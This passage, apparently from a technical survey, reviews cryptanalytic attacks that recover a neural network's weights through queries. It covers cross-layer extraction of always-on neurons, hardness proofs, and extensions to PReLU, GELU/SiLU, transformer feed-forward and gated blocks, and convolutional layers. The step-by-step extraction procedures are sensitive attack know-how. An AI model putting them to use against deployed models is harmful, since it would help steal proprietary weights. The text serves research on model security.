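| Active neurons besides C | Where the next-layer neuron switches | Ratio of the coefficients of u₁ and u₂ | Ratio if C did not exist |
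|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3u₁ + 4u₂ = 21 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| A only | 3u₁ + u₂ = 15 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 0 |
| B only | u₁ + 4u₂ = 17 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 3 |

The attacker would conclude from the first row alone that the weights on $A$ and $B$ are in the ratio 3 to 4, but the true ratio is 2 to 3. No choice of weights fits the second row, because neuron $B$ is off there and $u_2$ should have no effect, yet the boundary tilts with $u_2$. The test that sorts dual points by neuron can fail for the same reason.

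The same bias appears with many neurons. Take a small step along the next-layer neuron's boundary, and let $z_r$ be the resulting change in the output of neuron $r$. The next-layer neuron's value stays at zero, so the changes, each multiplied by its weight $w_r$, add up to zero. If neuron $k$ is missing, the attacker's sum is instead

$$\sum_{r\ne k}w_r z_r=-w_k z_k .$$

The attacker chooses the weights that bring this sum as close to zero as possible over all the measured steps. If the other neurons' changes partly predict $z_k$, the attacker can get closer to zero by giving those neurons weights that differ from the true ones. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and more data does not remove it.

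Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on the angle $\theta$ between the true signature (without the missing weight) and the estimate. The bound is zero only in special cases, such as when the missing neuron's changes are on average unrelated to those the attacker calculates for the target neuron. They then left one persistent neuron out of layer 9 and tried to recover neurons in layer 10, with 10 million dual points per network. The error, $1-\cos\theta$, closely matched the bound. It fell at first as they used more points per neuron, then levelled off.

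The error fell as networks got wider, in proportion to $1/d^{1.12}$ for digits and $1/d^{1.51}$ for clothing, where $d$ is the width. Across the widths tested, from 16 to 256, it shrank by factors of about 22 and 66, respectively. But an attacker cannot choose the target's width. These figures may also understate the damage, because the analysis assumes the attacker has still sorted the dual points correctly.

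### Recovering the neuron from the layer after it

Cross-layer extraction, the remedy that Ito and colleagues propose, uses the fact that an always-on neuron's ReLU does nothing. Its output is a linear function of the preceding layer's outputs, which the attacker can calculate. The attack works as follows:

1. Recover the signatures and signs of all the neurons in the layer that do switch.
2. Collect dual points of neurons in the next layer. For each one, calculate how small input changes affect both the recovered neurons' outputs and the preceding layer's outputs, and join the two lists of changes.
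3. Find a group of dual points that belong to the same next-layer neuron, and solve for its weights on the joined list.
4. Split the solution. One part holds the next-layer neuron's weights on the recovered neurons, and the other holds the always-on neuron's incoming weights, up to a common factor.
5. Add the always-on neuron to the copy without a ReLU, and continue with the ordinary attack.

In the example, let the unknown weights on $A$, $B$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ be $a$, $b$, $s$ and $t$. The ratios in the table give

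$$4(a+s)=3(b+t),\qquad a+s=3t,\qquad b+t=4s.$$

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives $12t=12s$, so $s=t$, $a=2s$ and $b=3s$. The weights are therefore (2, 3, 1, 1) up to a common factor. The last two entries are the signature of $C$, so the attacker has recovered that signature without seeing $C$ switch.

Step 3 needs a new matching test. Inside one linear region, the recovered neurons' outputs are themselves linear functions of the preceding layer's outputs. The joined list is therefore partly redundant, and the usual comparison of two dual points reports a match every time. The new test looks for weights $v$ that make the ratio

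$$\frac{v^{\top}Mv}{v^{\top}Lv}$$

as large as possible. Here $v^{\top}Mv$ is the total squared effect of input changes in all directions, and $v^{\top}Lv$ is the total for changes along the dual spaces only. For the right weights the denominator is close to zero and the numerator is not, while redundant combinations make both zero.

In tests on digit networks, three dual points were enough to tell a matching group from one with a single wrong member at widths 128 and 256, and four were enough at width 64. Searching all triples of $n$ points takes on the order of $n^3$ comparisons, which is polynomial but requires a lot of computation. A set of 100,000 points has about $1.7\times10^{14}$ triples, compared with five billion pairs. Ito and colleagues suggest finding one reliable pair or triple and then adding points to it one at a time.

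If a layer has several always-on neurons, each next-layer neuron reveals only a mixture of their weights. The attacker needs at least as many mixtures as there are always-on neurons, and can then count those neurons by counting the independent mixtures. Ito and colleagues tested this with 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons in the fourth layer, at widths 64, 128 and 256. The count was correct, and the space spanned by the recovered mixtures differed from the true one by an angle of about $10^{-8}$.

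The attacker still does not learn the individual weights of several always-on neurons, or the sign and bias of even one. In the example, the bias 5 of neuron $C$ has merged with the next neuron's −16 to give −11. The copy works without these values as long as the neurons stay on. A more practical problem is that an ordinary neuron's weights can get mixed in with those of the always-on neurons if it happens to be on at every dual point in a group. The method also assumes that the attacker can find dual points without numerical error, which is why Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the 2025 original as "entirely theoretical."

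In their later paper, Ito, Miura and Todo use the technique for the related problem of recovering unreachable weights, which none of the target neuron's own dual points reveal. Most of the target's weights are already known in that case, so they only need to solve for the missing ones.

### Absorbing the neuron into the next layer

In a footnote to their paper on the raw-output attack, Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected the next layer's linear map to absorb such neurons and leave a close copy.

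In the example, this works where $A$ and $B$ are both on. There $C$ equals $A+B+9$, so the next-layer neuron's value is exactly $3A+4B-7$ and the weights 3 and 4 absorb $C$ completely. Where $A$ is off, $u_1$ still changes $C$ but not $A$, so the absorption fails. To absorb $C$ everywhere, the next layer must also receive $u_1$ and $u_2$, which cross-layer extraction provides. The copy can still be an ordinary ReLU network, because two neurons can together pass on any number unchanged: $t=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$.

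The footnote is therefore correct that a close copy exists, but the 2024 attack lacks a step that would find it, such as cross-layer extraction.

### Trained and random networks

The two groups also found different kinds of neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on neurons only in networks that had just been randomly initialized, and none in their trained networks, which had up to eight hidden layers.

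Ito and colleagues used deeper networks, but the training may matter as much as the depth. They set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) to 0.00001 and started the biases at zero. Such small steps may leave a network closer to its random starting point. In the later paper, the same researchers trained networks with a rate 100 times higher and found some neurons that were off or almost off, but none that were always on. Those networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate. That paper also included a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, where they had to exclude only two neurons in layers 2 to 5 as always on or always off.

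For trained networks of up to about eight hidden layers, the available evidence favours Canales-Martínez and colleagues. The evidence for the exponential fall comes from the 20-layer networks. Training comparable networks at several learning rates and counting their always-on neurons would show how much of the fall remains under ordinary training.

### How much error the attacker accepts

Cross-layer extraction changes what the exponential count means. If a network has $n$ neurons that the attacker treats as always on and $m$ treated as always off, each in its rarer state on at most a share $q$ of inputs, the copy is correct on at least a share

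$$1-(n+m)\,q$$

of inputs, according to Ito and colleagues. An attacker who accepts errors on a share $\delta$ of random inputs can therefore ignore switches rarer than $\delta/N$, where $N$ is the total number of hidden neurons.

With 19 hidden layers of 256 neurons, $N$ is 4,864. For $\delta=1\%$, the attacker can ignore any switch that happens on fewer than about one input in 490,000. For the 2020 standard of one wrong input in a billion, the limit is about one in $5\times10^{12}$, which no realistic attacker could check. But both limits depend only on $N$ and $\delta$, so the number of searches stays polynomial in $N$ and $1/\delta$ however fast switches become rarer with depth. This assumes that cross-layer extraction works for every neuron the attacker treats as always on.

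The cost is exponential again if the attacker wants the copy to be right on every input, or uses the 2025 attack without this addition. The tolerated share also applies only to the kind of inputs the attacker drew. A neuron that is on for nearly all random noise could be off for many real photographs, and the bound would not cover the resulting errors.

### Whether the objection reaches raw outputs

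How rarely a neuron switches depends on the network and the inputs, not on what the oracle returns. An attacker who sees raw outputs can use critical points that are not on the decision boundary, find each one with far fewer queries, and cross many of them along a single line. These advantages reduce the work by polynomial factors, but a neuron that stays on still produces no bend in the output.

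Ito and colleagues make the same argument. If the attacker peeled off a layer with a neuron missing, the error would carry into the next layer. They expect a version of cross-layer extraction to help here too, but leave developing it as an open question. The algebra in the example supports this expectation, because it uses only the tilt of boundaries, which a raw-output attacker can also measure.

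However, they ran no raw-output experiments. They note that Liu and colleagues observed neurons of nearly this kind in their raw-output attack, but saw no need to identify them individually because the final layer could absorb them. The direct evidence against a practical problem is that the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues had no always-on neurons after training. For raw outputs, exponential growth with depth is therefore a well-founded possibility, but nobody in this dispute has yet measured it.

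## What has been proved about easy and hard networks

An experiment shows only that an attack works on the networks tested, while a theorem covers every network that meets its conditions. A theorem's usefulness to an attacker therefore depends on its assumptions about the queries, the depth, the weights and the accuracy of the copy. Hardness theorems usually concern the worst case. A class of networks counts as hard if it contains one family that no fast algorithm can recover, even if nearly all trained networks in the class are easy to recover.

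### What the outputs determine

An algorithm can recover a network's weights from its outputs only if the outputs determine those weights. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a typical tanh network determine its weights, up to reordering neurons and reversing signs. Negating a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function, because $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh(t)$. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes Fefferman's theorem as the first such result for networks with several layers. The theorem assumes that one knows the output at every possible input, and it does not give a fast method for finding the weights.

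With finitely many queries, a ReLU network can hide part of its function completely. Suppose an attacker queries a one-input network at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.42)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.45)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.48)$$

is zero at all eleven points, but between 0.42 and 0.48 it rises to 0.03 and falls back. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for any finite list of inputs, two different networks with three hidden neurons agree on the whole list. Choosing each query after seeing the previous answer does not help, since every answer is zero until a query lands on the bump. If the bump is only $2^{-50}$ wide, an attacker needs about $2^{50}$ queries to be certain of hitting it.

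Theorems about fast extraction therefore either exclude such networks or allow a small average error, which makes a narrow bump unimportant. Sarangi and colleagues show that the number of queries is not an obstacle when a small average error is allowed. If a network has $L$ layers and $q$ weights and biases, then any network of the same shape that agrees with it on $C\,L\,q\ln q$ random inputs, where $C$ depends on the accuracy required, is probably close to it on average. The remaining obstacle is the computing time needed to find a network that agrees on those inputs.

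### Fitting given data and asking for new data

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that finding a network that fits labeled data can be hard even at width two. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes their problem, which starts with a list of binary inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron gives every input its label. The neurons are threshold units, which output 1 if their value is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would lead to one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the result to ReLU networks.

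Blum and Rivest's result does not imply that model extraction is hard. In their problem, someone else supplies the data and can choose them to encode a hard puzzle, so there may be no network that fits. In extraction, a network that fits the oracle's answers always exists, and the attacker chooses the inputs. A learner given fixed data must work out which hidden neuron separates which examples, and the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of examples. An attacker who can make queries can search between two inputs with different labels, as in the label-only attacks, to find a point on one neuron's boundary. More points nearby reveal the rest of that boundary.

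Baum (1990), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm That Learns Two Hidden Unit Nets*, proved that a network with two hidden threshold units can be learned in polynomial time from examples and queries. The learned copy is probably right on most inputs. Baum extended the proof to four hidden units in 1991, but knew of larger networks and input distributions on which the method fails. Baum and Lang (1990), in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, learned random networks with 200 hidden units, but this result is experimental.

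### An exact algorithm for up to two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot (2021) proved the strongest theorem on polynomial-time extraction of ReLU networks, in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*. They count the output layer, so their three-layer network has two hidden layers. The attacker sees raw outputs, does not need to know the widths, and obtains a copy that matches the original network's output at every input.

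For one hidden layer, the algorithm works at any width. The attacker finds the bends along one input axis and recovers the signatures much as in the 2020 attack, but does not need to determine the signs. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$, a neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a linear function. The attacker can therefore choose every sign arbitrarily. The resulting errors add up to a single linear term, which the attacker measures at the end with a few more queries. With that term added, the copy computes the same function as the original network.

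For two hidden layers, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the bends along one axis and calculate the flat surface on which each one lies. Some surfaces belong to first-layer neurons and some to second-layer neurons.
2. Test each surface on the far side of every other surface. Discard the surfaces that turn, because they belong to second-layer neurons.
3. Find the first layer's signs by changing one neuron's value at a time, as in the preimage test of 2020.
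4. Invert the first layer to calculate inputs that produce any chosen non-negative values in it. The second layer can now be attacked as if it were the only hidden layer, using the identity to avoid its signs.

Steps 3 and 4 require a first layer no wider than the input. Step 3 also fails if the output stays constant on both sides of a boundary, so Daniely and Granot assume that a change in any first-layer output always affects the final output. They prove that this assumption holds for most random weights if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. A typical 100-100-350-1 network therefore qualifies, although an exhaustive sign search in its second layer would have to cover $2^{350}$ combinations. A 10-20-20-1 network does not qualify because its first layer is wider than its input.

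The weights must also be in "general position", which rules out coincidences such as two neurons sharing a boundary. The bump function above is another such coincidence. Its slope is zero on both sides, so an attacker who compares the slopes at the two ends of an interval sees no bend. If the last outgoing weight were 1.001 instead of 1, the slopes would be 0 and 0.001, and the attacker could find the bump quickly by repeatedly halving the interval.

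Only a vanishing share of weight settings violates general position. Adding a random number between $-2^{-d}$ and $2^{-d}$ to each weight, where $d$ is the number of inputs, almost certainly makes the network recoverable in polynomial time. But for 100 inputs these changes are smaller than $10^{-30}$, and 64-bit outputs are not precise enough to distinguish slopes that differ by so little. The theorem assumes exact outputs, which is why Daniely and Granot describe their work as mostly theoretical.

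A learner who accepts a small average error needs fewer conditions. Daniely and Granot note that Chen, Klivans and Meka showed in 2021 that such a learner can copy any network with one hidden layer in polynomial time, with the error measured on Gaussian inputs (each coordinate drawn from a bell curve). *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) considers a single ReLU with a known threshold, active on a share $p$ of Gaussian inputs. It shows that the number of queries grows as the smaller of $1/p$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed, plus a term roughly proportional to the number of input coordinates. Once $p$ falls below $\varepsilon$, making the neuron active less often no longer increases the number of queries.

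*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that queries can recover certain deeper networks that use polynomial activations instead of ReLUs. The algorithm runs in polynomial time at any fixed depth $L$, but the bound on the number of queries contains the width raised to a power of about $L^2$, or 9 at depth 3 and 64 at depth 8, ignoring smaller terms. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it does not prove that deeper networks require that many queries.

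### Random deep networks and learners that see only averages

Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* that the cost is exponential in depth for a weaker learner, one limited to statistical queries. This learner chooses a function of the input and output and receives the function's average over all inputs, to within some tolerance, but never sees an individual input with its output. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, can work from such averages.

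Their networks have random weights, and every neuron outputs only the sign of its value, +1 or −1. Each random layer makes two inputs less alike. If the cosine of the angle between them is $c$ before a layer, its expected value afterwards is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c.$$

A cosine of 0.9 between two inputs falls to about 0.71, 0.51, 0.34 and 0.22 over four layers, and to about 0.015 after ten. The outputs for different inputs become almost unrelated, so any average the learner queries is close to zero whatever the weights are. To do clearly better than guessing, the learner needs queries whose number or precision grows exponentially with depth.

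Das and colleagues left the same statement for ReLU networks as a conjecture. They also adjust each ReLU layer's outputs to have mean zero, because otherwise the network gives most inputs the same label as depth grows. Their argument therefore differs from the one about neurons that almost never switch, which applies to deep networks where the inputs become more alike from layer to layer. In experiments with ten million examples per network, their trained copies did well on shallow random ReLU networks but no better than guessing on deep ones.

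An attacker with an oracle can get the outputs for individual inputs, which can reveal much more than averages. Suppose a function outputs 1 when an odd number of bits in some secret subset of its $d$ input bits are 1. Learning the function from averages takes exponentially many queries at any useful tolerance, but an attacker with individual examples can learn it by solving roughly $d$ linear equations. The theorem of Das and colleagues therefore does not rule out a fast attack on a random deep network by chosen queries.

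### Hiding a function from every query

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds even when the learner can choose its queries and see the network's raw outputs. They start from a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function that uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into a single bit. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the function's output on a new input noticeably better than a coin toss, even after choosing many other inputs and seeing their outputs.

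A ReLU network can compute such a function $F$ with the key built into its weights. But the attacker may submit any real numbers, including values between 0 and 1 that $F$ was never designed for, and the network's slopes there could reveal the key. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prevent this by using a network of the form

$$f(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F(r(z))-\mathrm{bad}(z)\big).$$

The function $r$ rounds each coordinate to 0 or 1. Because a ReLU network is continuous, $r$ has to rise from 0 to 1 along a short ramp. The function $\mathrm{bad}$ is large whenever a coordinate lies on the ramp. Neither function depends on the key.

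For example, suppose the ramp runs from 0 to 0.1. Each coordinate's contribution to $\mathrm{bad}$ rises from 0 at −0.1 to 1 at 0, stays at 1 until 0.1, and returns to 0 at 0.2. The function $F(u_1,u_2)=u_1+u_2-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1)$, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, stands in for the secret function.

| Query z | r(z) | F | bad | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
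| (0.5, 0.8) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.15, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.05, −1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the first coordinate is on the ramp, and the output is zero whatever $F$ computes. Anyone who can look up $F$ at strings of bits can therefore answer every query to $f$. To do so, they replace each positive coordinate by 1 and every other coordinate by 0, look up $F$, subtract $\mathrm{bad}(z)$ and apply the ReLU. For (0.05, −1) this gives 1 − 1 = 0, as in the table. Real-valued queries give the attacker no information beyond the values of $F$ at bit strings. When there are many input coordinates, the ramps have to be narrower so that most random inputs avoid them all. On those inputs $f$ equals $F$, so an algorithm that quickly produced an accurate copy of $f$ would also predict $F$, which contradicts the assumption about $F$.

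The same argument applies in the label-only setting. If the label is 1 when $f$ exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise, one can again calculate every answer from $F$.

Computing $F$ takes four hidden layers for known pseudorandom functions, and rounding and the final subtraction add two more. The resulting network has six hidden layers, with widths polynomial in the number of inputs. Even at this fixed depth, any method that can extract every such network needs time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs. The theorem does not establish a particular rate such as $2^d$.

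It also depends on the unproved decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns problems related to discrete logarithms that a large quantum computer could solve. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues give a second version based on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. No fast quantum algorithm is known for this problem, but the resulting networks have a larger constant depth, which the paper does not specify.

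### Why ordinary trained networks can still be easy

The attacks on trained networks start from bends in the output. In the construction, the neurons that compute $F$ change value only while some coordinate is on a ramp, where the final ReLU holds the output at zero. The attacker sees bends from the rounding and from $\mathrm{bad}$, at positions that are public, but none from the neurons that contain the key. The heuristic polynomial attack depends on finding critical points for every important neuron, which it cannot do on this network. The network also violates Daniely and Granot's condition that changes in a layer always reach the output.

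Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. Training on examples of $F$ would fail, because no polynomial-time learner can predict a pseudorandom function from its examples, so someone who knows the key has to set the weights deliberately. The proof also needs these exact weights. Small random changes to them would add small errors to the outputs that depend on the hidden neurons, and looking up $F$ would no longer be enough to reproduce the outputs. So the theorem rules out a fast algorithm for extracting every deep network, but not one for extracting nearly all trained networks.

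### Where a proof exists

Learning becomes hard at fewer layers when the learner gets random examples instead of making queries. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove this hardness for two hidden layers with exact outputs and Gaussian inputs, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. Learning with rounding is a relative of learning with errors in which rounding replaces the random errors. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026), a preprint, proves a similar result for inputs on a uniform grid, assuming that lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Its result holds even against quantum learners. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for one hidden layer, but it needs a small amount of random noise in the outputs and assumes that a continuous version of learning with errors is hard.

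The table lists the combinations with a proof, together with the main gap. "Worst case" means that some networks in the class are hard.

| Hidden layers | What the learner receives | Networks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, any width | raw outputs of chosen queries | general position | exact copy in polynomial time |
| 1, any width | raw outputs of chosen queries | all | copy with small average error in polynomial time |
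| 2 | raw outputs of chosen queries | general position, first layer no wider than input, every change reaches the output | exact copy in polynomial time |
| 2 without these conditions, or 3 to 5 | raw outputs of chosen queries | all | no proof either way |
| 6 or more | raw outputs or labels of chosen queries | worst case | not polynomial, if decisional Diffie–Hellman holds |
| 1 | random examples with slight noise | worst case | not polynomial, if continuous learning with errors is hard |
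| 2 | random examples, exact outputs | worst case | not polynomial, if learning with rounding is hard |
| growing faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs | averages only | random networks with sign activations | exponential in depth |

Closing the gap between two and six hidden layers may be difficult. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues connect it to a long-standing open question about how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. Even a proof that closed the gap would cover only the worst case. Nobody has proved a polynomial upper bound or a superpolynomial lower bound for the trained networks with eight hidden layers in the raw-output experiments. Either proof would need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, covering properties such as how similar neighbouring neurons become and how rarely they switch.

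## Whether polynomial cost carries over to other networks

Nearly all the attacks described so far target fully connected ReLU networks, and most assume that the attacker knows the network's shape. Many networks in use have other activation functions, share weights between neurons or have a secret architecture. Some of these differences make the cost of finding signs exponential again, while others reduce it.

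### Activations that pass negative values on

The parametric ReLU, or PReLU, leaves a positive number unchanged and multiplies a negative one by a slope $s$, learned separately for each neuron during training. Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked networks with slopes between 0 and 1. Such a network is still piecewise linear, so its neurons have critical points. At a critical point, the slope of the output changes $1-s$ times as much as it would with a ReLU. This factor is the same for all of a neuron's weights, so it cancels in the signature.

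The sign tests depend on inactive neurons passing nothing on, but inactive PReLU neurons still pass on a scaled signal. The preimage test looks for two inputs with equal outputs, and a PReLU neuron changes the output on both sides of its boundary. The neuron wiggle compares a change of 1 on the active side with a change of $s$ on the inactive side, where a ReLU would give zero. If $s$ is 0.95 for every neuron, the vector of changes in the layer's outputs is less than 3% longer on the active side, compared with about 41% for a ReLU layer under full control.

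The wiggle made many mistakes on these networks, even with 200 critical points per neuron and perfect earlier layers.

| Network | Slopes | Wrong signs, layer 1 | Wrong signs, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196-50-50-1 | 0 to 1 | 2 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 196-100-100-1 | 0 to 1 | 14 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| 200-150-150-1 | 0.9 to 1 | 40 of 150 | 42 of 150 |
| 250-200-200-1 | 0.9 to 1 | 49 of 200 | 52 of 200 |
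| 784-210-210-1, digits | 0.9 to 1 | 29 of 210 | 48 of 210 |

Using 2,000 and then 4,000 points per neuron on the last two networks corrected none of the errors. Even if an attacker knew which 52 signs were wrong or in doubt, trying every combination would take $2^{52}$ (about $4.5\times10^{15}$) trials. If about a quarter of the signs stay wrong as layers get wider, the attack again takes time exponential in width.

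Chen, Dong and colleagues avoid the search by splitting each neuron in two. One half passes on only positive values and the other only negative ones. Suppose a neuron has slope 0.25 and the next layer multiplies its output by 4. A positive value $y$ then contributes $4y$ to the next layer, and a negative one contributes $4\times0.25y=y$. Signature recovery in the next layer finds a weight of 4 on the positive half and 1 on the negative half. Dividing the smaller weight by the larger gives the slope. The larger weight marks the active side, so if the attacker had the sign wrong, it would appear on the half they call negative.

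Each critical point in the next layer reveals one of the two weights for every neuron, so the attacker merges several points to get both. The number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of the width. This method recovered every sign in all the networks in the table.

PReLU also changes the loss of rank. Inactive neurons still pass changes on, so they take away none of the attacker's degrees of freedom. But they contribute to every equation, so the attacker has to solve for all of a neuron's weights at once, instead of only the roughly half that connect to active neurons. The attack fails when a hidden layer is wider than the input or any earlier layer, because the next layer's neurons have more unknown weights than the attacker has degrees of freedom. The 2020 attack on ReLU networks has a looser limit of about twice that width. Chen, Dong and colleagues confirmed this limit by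 running the 2020 attack's code on networks such as 10-30-30-1, where it failed.

They describe their attack as polynomial in queries and time, but this claim covers only networks within the width limit. The largest network they fully extracted was a 784-60-1 digit network with 47,221 parameters. With two hidden layers, the largest were 64-32-32-1 for networks trained on random data and 196-20-20-1 for digit networks. When they tried networks with 784 inputs and two hidden layers, the refinement step failed for some neurons and stopped the attack. They saw the same failure in large ReLU networks and did not find the cause.

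Other researchers have extended this work to attacks that use only the network's output labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers PReLU in this label-only setting, along with several activations that earlier attacks had not addressed, such as Leaky ReLU (which has one fixed slope) and the step function. *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the limits that earlier label-only attacks placed on PReLU slopes and network structure.

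### Smooth activations

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, commonly use smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU. GELU multiplies a number $t$ by the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $t$. It gives 2.996 at $t=3$ and −0.004 at $t=-3$, so it closely follows the ReLU away from zero. Near zero it curves gradually, while the ReLU's slope changes abruptly at $t=0$.

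In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) attack networks whose activations are nearly linear outside a narrow band, such as GELU, SiLU, SELU and the sigmoid. They use higher-order derivatives and compare the linear zones on either side of the band. For GELU, the difference in slope between the two zones is the neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming weights, as with a ReLU. They report that signatures are easier to recover with several activations than with ReLU, and that an attacker can identify a secret activation function.

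Comparing zones requires two measurements that lie outside every neuron's band, including the target neuron's. As a rough calculation, if each band independently covers 1% of inputs, a random input avoids all of them with a probability of 8% at width 256 and $4\times10^{-14}$ at width 3,072, which would make the cost exponential in width. But if an attacker can submit larger inputs, each first-layer band covers a smaller share of them. If that share shrinks as $1/d$, the probability stays near 37% at any width $d$, and the cost remains polynomial. Larger inputs don't help in a network that rescales its inputs to a standard size, as transformers do inside each block.

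Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, use the curved part itself. A transformer block contains a feed-forward branch with one hidden layer, and they assume the attacker can send any vector directly into this branch and see its raw output. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of one output number. For a branch with $m$ hidden neurons it equals

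$$H(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\,\varphi''(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\,w_jw_j^{\top},$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the neuron's incoming weights and bias, $c_j$ is its outgoing weight and $\varphi''$ is the activation's second derivative. A ReLU has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the critical point, so this method cannot be used on it. With a smooth activation, every neuron contributes a multiple of its own table $w_jw_j^{\top}$. Different outputs mix the same tables in different proportions, and the attacker looks for one set of directions that explains all the mixtures.

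The attacker estimates the Hessian from differences between outputs at nearby points. For an input of $d$ numbers, this takes one query at the centre, two for each coordinate and four for each pair of coordinates:

$$1+2d+4\cdot\frac{d(d-1)}{2}=2d^2+1.$$

This is 8,193 queries for $d=64$. The same queries give a Hessian for each number in the output, so an attacker needs only one set of queries to get the 16 Hessians that Hasan and Vassilev used.

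Counting unknowns suggests that the number of Hessians need not grow with width. Suppose the hidden layer is four times as wide as the input, so 64 inputs feed 256 neurons. Each Hessian provides 2,080 distinct entries but adds 256 unknown proportions to the 256 × 63 unknowns that describe the directions. The attacker needs at least nine Hessians to have as many measurements as unknowns, and this minimum falls to about eight for very large $d$. The number of queries is therefore polynomial, on the order of $d^2$. The computing time is not guaranteed to be polynomial, because the attacker searches for the directions by numerical optimisation from several random starting points, and this search can end at a wrong solution.

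The directions Hasan and Vassilev recovered from image-classifying transformers are also much less accurate than the weights recovered in the ReLU attacks, which are often correct to within a millionth. The transformer directions had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, or angles of about 23 and 20 degrees.

A wrong sign matters less here than in the neuron wiggle's setting. GELU and SiLU, like the ReLU, satisfy $\varphi(t)-\varphi(-t)=t$, so in a single hidden layer the attacker can correct wrong signs with one linear term. Signs still matter when further layers follow. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers expansive networks and smooth activations. Its method found every sign in the paper's benchmark with 30% to 74% fewer queries than the wiggle.

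Many recent language models use a gated branch, where each hidden neuron multiplies an activated number by a second number that has no activation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) shows that negating the input reveals the sign of the weight vector that produces the first number. Suppose the two numbers are 2 and 3 before the first is activated. With SiLU, the neuron outputs 1.762 × 3 = 5.285 for the original input and (−0.238) × (−3) = 0.715 for the negated one. The outputs sum to exactly 6, the product of 2 and 3. If the first weight vector had the opposite sign, the sum would be −6, but the difference would still be 4.57. The attacker can find the vector's direction, up to sign, from the difference, and its sign from the sum. This works only without biases, because a bias does not change sign with the input.

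### Finding the layer sizes

Shen and colleagues guess a layer's width, starting at one neuron and working upward, and look for two signs that the guess is right. The attacker orders the candidate neurons by how often their signatures recur, so real neurons usually come first. If the layer has three neurons and the attacker guesses five, the last two do not exist, and the neurons of the next layer have zero weights on them. A recovered list of these weights, such as (2, −1, 4, 0, 0), ends in one zero for each surplus neuron.

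The other sign of a missed neuron comes from the preimage test. The missed neuron's value changes along with that of the neuron under test, so the output differs from the original for both of the attacker's trial inputs instead of matching for one.

The attacker recognises the last hidden layer by its output coefficients, which are the same at every input. The layer's width is the number of neurons the attacker must recover before the oracle's output is a linear function of their outputs at every input, not just within one region.

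Guessing upward repeats part of the attack at most $d+1$ times for a layer of width $d$, so a polynomial attack stays polynomial. The order of the candidates is less reliable in deep, narrow networks, where some of the largest groups come from neurons in later layers. A neuron that never switches produces no critical points, so the attacker would count one neuron too few.

### Convolutional layers

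A convolutional network for images applies one small table of weights, called a kernel, to every part of the picture. Each position of the kernel acts like a neuron that is connected only to the patch beneath it, and all positions share the same weights. With an input of four numbers and the kernel (2, −1), the three neurons have weights

$$(2,-1,0,0),\quad(0,2,-1,0),\quad(0,0,2,-1).$$

Six non-zero weights contain only two unknowns. LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, has 150 kernel weights in its first convolutional layer and 2,400 in its second. Fully connected layers with the same numbers of inputs and outputs would have about 4.8 million and 1.9 million weights.

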